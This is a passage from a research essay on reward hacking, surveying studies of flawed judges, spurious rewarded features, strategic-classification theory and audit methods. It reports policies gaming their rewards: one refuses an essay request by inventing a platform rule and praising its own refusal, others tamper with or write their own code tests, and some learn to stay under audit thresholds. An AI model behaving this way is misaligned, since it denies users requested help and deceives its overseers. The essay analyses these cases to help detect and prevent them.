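The researchers trained with the same weighted sum in three other domains, and in creative and practical writing the policy improved. Its appropriateness, measured here with general criteria such as relevance and lack of repetition, rose by 16 points. Two judges from different companies compared its answers with the untrained policy's without seeing a rubric, and preferred the untrained answers in 0% and 1.4% of the pairs they decided. The writing reward also favored unrequested material, by 18.9 points, so inspecting the reward would have raised the same suspicion as in medicine. The researchers don't know why writing improved. They tested whether placing the extra material inside the answer or at the end made a difference, and found at most a small effect.

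In science, which policy did better depended on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy in only 1.2% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges weighed these qualities differently. Listing many relevant items is useful in a literature review but harmful in a reply to a parent whose baby has a fever. On a benchmark of research questions where broad coverage is the aim, the weighted sum slightly outperformed ProRubric, 62.9 to 61.1.

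### How often is a gain wrong?

These cases show that features that are easy to produce can be genuine, but not how often they are. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues come closest to measuring that frequency in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on medical and science rubrics, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they looked for criteria that the judge credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. Three stronger models then graded the same responses, and they counted a new credit as wrong if all three models rejected it.

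| Domain | Judge | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These figures measure the judge's mistakes, which are not quite the same as spurious features. A credit is wrong when the judge gave credit for something the response hadn't done. The estimate is also conservative, because a credit counts as wrong only if all three models reject it.

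The starting levels in medicine follow roughly from the judges' ordinary error rates. The untrained policy's answers meet about 25 of every 100 criteria. The weak judge wrongly rejects 6.8 of these and wrongly accepts about 10.3 of the rest, so it credits 28.5, and 36% of those credits are wrong. The strong judge wrongly rejects 3.2 and wrongly accepts 4.8, so 18% of its credits are wrong. Both percentages are close to what Mahmoud and colleagues measured early in training.

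The rise to 65% under the weak judge has two possible explanations, which the figures alone can't distinguish and which may both be true. The policy may have run out of criteria it could really meet. At the judge's original error rates, 65% of new credits would be wrong if the responses met only 9% of the criteria in question. Or the policy may have learned to write responses that this judge wrongly accepts, in which case the judge's false acceptance rate on unmet criteria would have to rise from about 14% to 45%.

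Even a strong judge rewarded cheap features most. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the policy improved at very different rates on different kinds of criteria:

| Kind of criterion | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimers | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentioning a topic | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Listing items | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Stating a specific fact | 21.1% | 33.7% |
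| Being correct throughout | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoiding something undesirable | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The criteria near the top are generally easier to meet than those near the bottom, which fits the argument about effort. A needed safety warning is genuine, but the warnings here seem to have added little. The three stronger models rated the answers without a rubric on a scale of 1 to 7, and safety fell from 5.76 to 5.61 while the share of disclaimer criteria met more than doubled. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness fell by 2.91. Overall, the models preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves out important qualities.

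### How the verdict depends on the base rate

Suppose a developer sees the policy gain credit through a feature that is cheap to produce. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the credit is wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{cheap})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{cheap})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{cheap}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{cheap}\mid\text{right})}.$$

The first factor on the right is the base rate, expressed as odds, which comes from the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. The second is how many times more common easy-to-raise features are among wrong credits than among right ones. In the earlier invented example, 80% of spurious features and 20% of genuine ones were easy to raise, so this ratio is 4.

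Another experiment in the same study suggests that the ratio can be much lower. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the untrained policy the medical rubric along with each question. The three stronger models judged that it then met about 75% of the rubric by weight, up from 25% without the rubric, so the policy could produce most of what the rubric covered on request. If the right credits in training resemble the rubric as a whole, the ratio would be at most 1/0.75, or 1.33, even if every wrong credit came from a feature the policy could produce on request.

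| Source of the new credits | Wrong, before considering cost | Wrong if the feature is cheap, ratio 1.33 | Wrong if the feature is cheap, ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong medical judge | 18% | 23% | 47% |
| Weak medical judge, early in training | 39% | 46% | 72% |
| Weak medical judge, late in training | 65% | 71% | 88% |

Under the strong judge, a gain from an easily produced feature is probably right even at the higher ratio, so a developer who penalized every such gain would usually be wrong. Late in training under the weak judge, a new credit is probably wrong however hard the feature was to produce. Knowing how easy a feature is to produce therefore helps mainly when the base rate is in between.

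The ratio also depends on how the developer measures how hard a feature is to produce. If the measure is rarity before training, many of the same criteria would count as hard to produce, because the untrained policy met only a quarter of them without being asked. The two measures also disagreed in the CHERRL experiments, where self-praise was easy to produce on request but slow to appear in training.

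Base rates from other experiments also vary. Annotators in the Adv-RM study, who judged whole responses rather than single criteria, rated only about one in five plainly over-optimized responses worse than an ordinary one.

The table counts a credit as right whenever the response meets the criterion, even if that doesn't help the reader. The models' preference for the untrained answers suggests that many credits under the strong judge were like this. If half of the right credits in that run didn't help the reader, the spurious share of gains would be 18% plus half of 82%, or 59%. Most gains would then be spurious, whether or not they were easy to produce, even though the policy, the judge and the responses would be the same.

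## Does the criterion need a gold reference after all?

Suppose that during training, the share of a policy's answers that end with a short summary climbs from 5% to 90%. This could happen in a world where readers find the summaries useful, or in one where they skip them and would have preferred the shorter answer. Both worlds have the same preference data, because good answers in the original comparisons tended to have summaries whether or not the summaries made them good. They also have the same reward model, SFT policy, KL penalty and random seed, and a summary is equally easy to write in both.

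The policy trains only on the reward model's score, so readers' opinions of the summaries don't affect the run. It therefore gets the same rewards, makes the same updates and writes the same responses in both worlds.

Any rule that judges the summaries from the run must reach the same conclusion in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. The rule can use how early the summaries appeared, how fast they spread, how hard they are to write, or the reward model's activations, but these are all the same in both worlds. A developer who gave summaries a 60% chance of being worthless before the run should still give them 60% after it.

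A developer might reply that features which rise this easily have usually turned out to be worthless. That is a sensible reason for suspicion, but it comes from earlier cases that somebody checked. Mahmoud and colleagues needed three stronger models to find out how often a judge's new credits were wrong, and the rate differed greatly between judges. If she borrows one of these rates, she is using a gold reference from someone else's experiment, and she has to guess which experiment hers resembles.

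A researcher would soon learn whether the summaries make the answers better if she had readers compare the same answers with and without them. The training run can't replace that test, but it does give her a reason to test summaries before a thousand other features.

### When someone sees the outcome

The most favorable result for learning from pressure comes from Bechavod and colleagues, who add exactly this missing information. In their model, a scorer predicts an outcome from a person's features and publishes the weights. People change their features to raise their scores, and the scorer then sees how each of them actually turns out. The true outcome is

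$$y=\beta^{*}\!\cdot x+\text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the list of features after any changes. A feature is meaningful if its true weight in $\beta^*$ isn't zero. The scorer doesn't know $\beta^*$ and proceeds in rounds:

1. Publish the current estimate of the weights.
2. Let a batch of people respond. Each person spends a whole budget on the feature with the highest ratio of published weight to cost.
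3. Record their new features and their true outcomes, and refit the weights by least squares to all the data so far.

Their example is university admissions. Past records might show that both high-school grades and the make of car a student's parents drive to visit day predict success at university, though only the grades matter. To use invented numbers, suppose the car score always equals the grade score in the old records, and success equals the grade score. Then every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the records perfectly, including one that puts all the weight on cars, so we can't tell from the records whether cars matter.

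Now the university publishes a weight of 0.3 on grades and 0.7 on cars. Renting a good car is easier than studying, so applicants rent cars. Each applicant's car score goes up by 1, but their success at university doesn't change.

| Weight on grades | Weight on cars | Prediction error in the old records | Prediction error once applicants rent cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
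| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only a zero weight on cars fits both sets of records. If 0.7 had been the right weight, the new students would have done better by as much as the formula predicted, and the university would have kept it. Instead, the university drops cars from its formula, and the next applicants turn to studying.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that this works in general. With $d$ features and $T$ people, split into about $d$ batches, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to $d\sqrt{d\log d/T}$, so quadrupling the number of people halves the error. The pressure acts as an experiment, but the method still needs observed outcomes. The old records alone couldn't separate the effect of cars from that of grades, and a rush of rented cars wouldn't have helped if nobody had followed the students through university.

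In this procedure, how easily a feature can be raised only affects which feature people try first. It is not evidence that the feature is spurious. A meaningful feature that is easy to raise gets tried early and keeps its weight, which a rule against easily raised features would prevent.

The guarantee covers only features that people have changed, and refitting can also get stuck. In one of the paper's examples, two features are worth 1 and 2 per unit and take the same effort to change, but the initial weights favor the one worth 1. Everyone improves that feature, so the data fix its weight at 1 and leave the other weight undetermined. The usual way to choose among equally good fits is to take the smallest weights, which gives the untried feature a weight of zero, so nobody tries the better feature. Bechavod and colleagues avoid this by choosing a fit with a large weight on something untried.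 For a reward model, that would mean rewarding a policy for features that nobody has confirmed to be good, to see what happens. A developer could do this in a test run with gold labels but hardly in a product.

Several other assumptions look doubtful for language models. The model assumes that people make real changes, such as studying for an exam. Cheating raises the exam score without adding knowledge, so a scorer who sees only cheating would conclude that exam scores don't matter. A policy can cheat in the same way by claiming to have checked a result when it hasn't. Gold labels would correctly remove the reward for that claim, but a reward model that can't tell claimed checks from real ones would also stop rewarding real checks.

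People in the model also change one feature at a time, and different people may choose different ones, whereas a policy tends to raise length, headings and lists together. The guarantee weakens as features move together more closely, and if two features always moved together, no amount of data could show which of them affected the outcome. The model gives each feature a single fixed weight, but the value of extra length depends on how long the answer already is.

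### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, put the difference between a genuine and a spurious response to a scoring rule in causal terms. A person who adapts to the rule is gaming it if the score changes and the true outcome doesn't. The person is improving if the outcome rises too. For a rule $f$, they define the improvement it causes as

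$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\text{ after people adapt to }f\,]-\mathbb{E}[\,Y\,],$$

where $Y$ is the true outcome.

Their example is a company that hires software engineers and favors applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule produces better engineers if contributing builds skill. But skilled engineers may simply contribute more, in which case the rule leads the same engineers to spend their evenings contributing without getting better at the job. The company's records can look the same either way.

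A rule can also cause improvement while rewarding something that has no effect on the outcome. Suppose preparation raises quality, quality raises a visible sign of it, and the rule rewards only the sign. People can change the sign directly, change their preparation, or do both, and the effort required depends on how the two changes interact. In one version of the paper's example, everybody raises the sign by 1 regardless of the interaction, but the effect on quality varies. If preparing makes the sign easier to change directly, people also prepare more, and quality rises by 0.5. If preparing doesn't affect how hard the sign is to change, quality stays the same. If preparing makes the sign harder to change, quality falls by 0.5.

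Something like the favorable case may have happened when Singhal and colleagues rewarded a policy only for length and its answers also improved somewhat.

Miller and colleagues then prove that designing a rule that causes improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. A procedure that always found such a rule, or reported that none exists, would also reveal the direction of causation. For example, it could be used to look for a rule that raises skill when people can change only their contributions. If contributing builds skill, such a rule exists, assuming that some change to a cause always raises its effect on average. If skill only leads to contributions, changing contributions cannot raise skill, and the procedure will report that no such rule exists. Using the procedure once for each pair of linked variables would settle the direction of every link.

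Records alone generally can't settle the causal directions, so the machine also needs experiments or assumptions. Miller and colleagues stress that this barrier isn't computational. A designer can succeed by experimenting, but probably not by avoiding causal questions altogether.

Miller and colleagues prove a similar result about costs that bears directly on the argument from effort. Several earlier papers on scoring rules assume that an action costs nothing unless it raises true quality, and costs more the more it raises quality. If a policy's production costs worked like that, the argument would be exact, and a developer could identify the spurious features by checking which ones are free to change. Miller and colleagues show that in a simple linear model two cost lookups per feature would be enough, one for raising it and one for lowering it. But anyone who could build such a cost function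 from data would already have solved the causal problem.

Developers measure a policy's costs rather than build its cost function. The units, safety warnings and false proofs in the previous section show that measured costs often don't track quality.

In some newer models, gaming and improvement can happen together. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026), people just below a pass mark raise whichever feature lifts their score most easily until they reach the mark. Their chance of success then matches that of people who started with the same features. If this raises a group's chance from 40% to 55%, a quarter of those who would have failed now succeed, and the other three quarters only look better.

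With a single feature, the best pass mark lies between the mark that ignores adaptation and the mark that treats all adaptation as gaming. By analogy, a reward model should probably partly discount an inflated feature rather than penalize it.

The size of the discount still depends on outcomes after people adapt, which are unknown before the rule is deployed. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate them from the original records by assuming that the relation between features and success stays the same when people change their features. This already assumes an answer to the question of the two worlds. In the admissions example, it would mean predicting the same success for a family that rents a car as for a family that owns one.

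### What stands in for the truth

The methods in earlier sections all use some information about quality besides the proxy reward. Adv-RM, ARA, PARED and Cooper use it for training, while the CHERRL and ProRubric experiments use it to measure the effects of training.

| Method or experiment | What stands in for true quality | How the stand-in fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | A second reward model, and the assumption that decent SFT responses are better than suspected exploits | The two reward models share errors, so neither flags them |
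| ARA | Preferred answers from the preference data, checked against task-specific ground truth | A good answer of an unfamiliar kind can count as an exploit |
| PARED | Demonstrations written by GPT-5.1 | An improvement on the demonstrations looks like a fault |
| Cooper | A rule-based program that compares answers with known solutions | It rejects more than a third of correct answers, and most tasks have no such program |
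| CHERRL | The judge without the planted bonus | Nobody has a clean copy of a judge whose flaws arose by themselves |
| ProRubric | Criteria on which physicians agreed, graded by another language model | The criteria cover only what the physicians thought to include, and the grader can be wrong |

A stand-in for the gold reference doesn't have to be perfect, and Cooper's program is far from it. Most importantly, the stand-in shouldn't share the proxy's mistakes, whereas reward models in an ensemble often share each other's.

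### A gold judge that the policy fooled

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that even a strong gold judge can share the proxy's mistakes. They repeated the design of Gao and colleagues, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models on these scores to act as judges. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to reason first by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained policies on the small judges' scores.

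Judges that scored immediately produced the familiar pattern, in which most policies reached the top score of 9 from their own judge while the gold judge's score rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither a KL penalty nor written criteria from the gold judge prevented it.

Policies trained with the reasoning judges seemed to do much better. Their scores from the gold judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Nearly every experiment in this field detects exploitation by comparing the proxy score with the gold score, and a developer who did that here would have called the training a success.

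Liu and colleagues then inspected over 100 responses by hand and found that a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B consistently used the same strategy. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbade writing essays. It added a line marking the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a rule prohibiting what the user had asked for.

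The gold judge's instructions already contained rules against such tricks, because preliminary experiments had turned up similar ones. Adding more rules aimed at this pattern didn't help. The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and o4-mini at 79.8%. Policies that started from two Qwen models didn't do as well there, so the trick may depend on the starting model.

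In a control experiment, Liu and colleagues trained other reasoning judges without showing them the gold judge's reasoning. In the 4-billion-parameter version, agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses was almost the same, 85.1 against 85.9 on a 100-point scale. But policies trained with these judges showed ordinary over-optimization, which the gold judge detected. Training the proxy to imitate the gold judge's reasoning therefore made the gold judge less useful as a check. This is probably because the proxy also learns the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that exploits them scores well with both judges.

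Only people reading the answers could tell the two worlds apart here, and they didn't need to read many because the refusals were obvious. A subtler exploit with the same effect on both judges could have been mistaken for progress.

### An assumption in place of labels

A developer could also try to avoid gold labels by limiting how far the policy moves. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) works out what this requires. It starts with a reference policy, which for a chatbot is the SFT policy. A score counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with true reward across that policy's behavior is positive. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

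One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the rest of the traffic. When people drive normally, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times. A policy trained on average speed parks cars on the highway's on-ramps, so the highway flows freely while everyone on the ramp waits indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the problem didn't show up in the correlation between speed and journey time.

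Their main theorem limits the damage. For a chatbot, let $\Delta$ be the change in average reward from the reference policy to the trained one, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a reward under the reference policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures the distance between the trained policy and the reference policy. It is 1 if the trained policy's responses are, on average, twice as likely under it as under the reference policy. Suppose $\chi^2$ is 1 and the proxy reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations. With $r=0.8$, true reward must have risen by at least 0.38 standard deviations. With $r=0.4$, the lower limit is −0.04, so the policy may have become worse.

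The bound is a worst case. It assumes that any part of the proxy that doesn't follow true reward could work against true reward, so it holds whether or not summaries help and can't be used to tell which is the case. It limits how far the policy may go in pursuing summaries, and if they are useful, the developer loses part of the improvement.

Labels are also still needed to measure $r$, because it is a correlation with true reward. They only have to cover the reference policy's responses, not the trained policy's, so a developer can collect them once, before training. Without labels, any value of $r$ would be a guess. If the trained policy writes something that the reference policy would never write, the theorem no longer applies.

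The theorem suggests penalizing $\chi^2$ divergence instead of the KL divergence that RLHF usually penalizes. As a response becomes more unusual, the KL penalty grows slowly, while the $\chi^2$ penalty grows exponentially. In the RLHF test, which used a large reward model as the gold reference, the reference policy scored 16.37 and a policy with no penalty fell to 9.16. The best policy with a KL penalty scored 16.81, and the best with a $\chi^2$ penalty scored 16.94. Both penalties avoided the collapse but improved only slightly on the reference policy.

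These figures are for the penalty strength that scored best on true reward, so choosing it also required a gold reference. In the other environments, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a policy directly on the true reward for comparison. They left that comparison out here because, with enough optimization pressure, a policy could hack their "true" reward model too.

### Where to spend the labels

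Even when a developer needs gold labels, getting them sometimes takes almost no work. Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge wrongly accepted their 14 patterns on 471 problems. Nobody had to grade anything, because a pattern such as a lone "{" is wrong on every problem. To find out which patterns the policy produced, they needed 4,000 sampled responses, about 5% of what one training run generates. Predicting which exploit comes first therefore does depend on a gold reference, but one that takes little work to obtain.

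Testing whether a feature such as a summary helps readers requires people. Suppose readers compare pairs of answers that are identical except for the feature, without knowing which version came from the policy. If they choose the answer with a helpful feature 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a feature that does nothing, a standard sample-size calculation gives about 200 comparisons to detect the difference four times out of five. If they choose it 70% of the time, about 50 are enough. At 200 comparisons each, testing the ten features that rose most in a run would take roughly 2,000, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on 100,000.

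Comparing randomly chosen answers would be much less efficient. If just one answer has a summary in one pair out of ten, a developer needs ten times as many pairs, and the answers in each pair will also differ in other ways that influence the reader. Watching the policy shows which features increased during optimization, and those are the ones worth editing out and testing.

However, testing features one by one will miss a lot. Wang, Du and colleagues wrote eight rules that each removed one behavior from a response, such as formatting, disclaimers or closing summaries, and rescored what was left. Together, the rules explained only 6% to 30% of the growth in the gap between proxy and gold reward. Adding length raised this to at most half. Much of the rest came from behavior that no simple edit removes, such as invented facts. In most of their runs, the gold models valued closing summaries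 more than the proxy did, so a developer who had penalized summaries for being easy to write would have moved the proxy further from the gold models.

#### Checking whole responses

The alternative is to give gold labels to some of the policy's complete responses while it trains. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied which responses to label. They trained policies on coding problems using a weak check that the policies could cheat, for example by writing their own test function. The full set of tests was more reliable but impractical to run on every response.

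GRPO reinforces a passing response more strongly when fewer others in its group pass, which is why exploitation was confined to hard problems in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues. With 16 responses per prompt, the advantage is 3.75 for a lone pass, 1.68 for each of four passes and 0.56 for each of twelve. Li and colleagues therefore ran the strong check on whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes, until they had checked a set share of all passing responses.

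The reward for a caught exploit also matters. In the LeetCode experiment, a pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. Giving a caught exploit 0.5 only stops training from reinforcing it. Li and colleagues gave it −2.5, as far below a failure as a pass is above it. In a group where every pass is an exploit, this exactly reverses the training update.

Training started from a policy that cheated in 24% of its responses. Targeted checks of about a third of passing responses cut cheating to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Under the same penalty and budget rule, cheating late in training was 36% to 52% when groups were checked in random order and 46% to 56% when single responses were checked at random. The targeted checks also used about half as many labels, because the budget was a share of passing responses and fewer responses passed once the cheating stopped. On Countdown-Code,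 a number puzzle in which a policy can tamper with its own tests, targeted checks stayed within about two points of the accuracy from checking everything, with 28% of the labels. When caught exploits received the milder 0.5, targeting worked no better than random choice.

When only one sample in a group passes, it may be an exploit or a correct solution to a hard problem. GRPO reinforces it equally strongly in either case. Penalizing every lone pass would therefore also penalize correct solutions to hard problems. The strong check distinguishes the two cases, while the pass count only shows where a mistake would do the most harm.

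Wang, Du and colleagues got a less encouraging result for targeting. They checked a share of responses by replacing the proxy reward with the gold reward, and penalized the policy when the proxy had overrated a response by too much. At the same expected penalty, checking more responses with a smaller penalty worked better than checking few with a large one. Going from 2% to 20% of responses raised the policy's win rate by about 4 points, and rare checks with severe penalties were barely better than none. Targeted checks, which picked responses that the training proxy scored much higher than a proxy from a different model family did, worked no better per label than random ones. They also found slightly more responses than expected just below the threshold for a check, a first sign that policies learn to avoid it.

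The two results probably differ because the rules use different information. Disagreement between proxies misses whatever both overrate, and a policy can stay under a fixed threshold. A policy could evade Li and colleagues' rule only by cheating in most of a group's responses at once, which would make the advantage from each exploit much smaller. Their setting was also easier, since code either passes the full tests or doesn't, while chat quality is a matter of degree.

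*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses the labels differently. It checks a random 25%, 50% or 100% of the responses that the verifier accepted, estimates how much of the training update comes from wrongly accepted ones, and subtracts that part. With a 25% check, each error found counts four times, which keeps the estimate right on average. Li and colleagues tested two corrections that also scale up the errors they find. On Countdown-Code, both ended about 6 to 12 points lower in accuracy than targeted checks with the same budget, because their estimates, though right on average, were noisy enough to hurt training.

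#### Labels for chat responses

Most chat responses have no strong check, so the labels have to be preferences. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the largest reduction in the number of labels needed. They updated a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and its reward model together after every 64 comparisons. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A hundred small scoring networks on top of the reward model predicted which response in each pair people would prefer, and an annotator compared the pair on which the predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy did as well as one trained the usual way on 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses.

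The annotator was itself a reward model, built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it also judged the final policies. The tenfold saving therefore applies to learning that model's preferences. The projected thousandfold saving at a million comparisons is extrapolated from the fitted curves.

The selection rule can also miss inflated features. All hundred networks share most of the reward model underneath them. If that model has learned that summaries are good, the networks will tend to agree about summaries, and pairs that differ mainly in having one will seldom reach the annotator. Uncertainty is a good guide to what the reward model hasn't learned yet, but a poor guide to what it has learned wrongly. To find those errors, a developer would want labels on features that are becoming more common and about which the reward model is confident. The experiments by Asghari and colleagues don't include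 such a rule, but it would mostly need data on which features have become more common since the start and how consistently the reward model favors them, which a training run already records.
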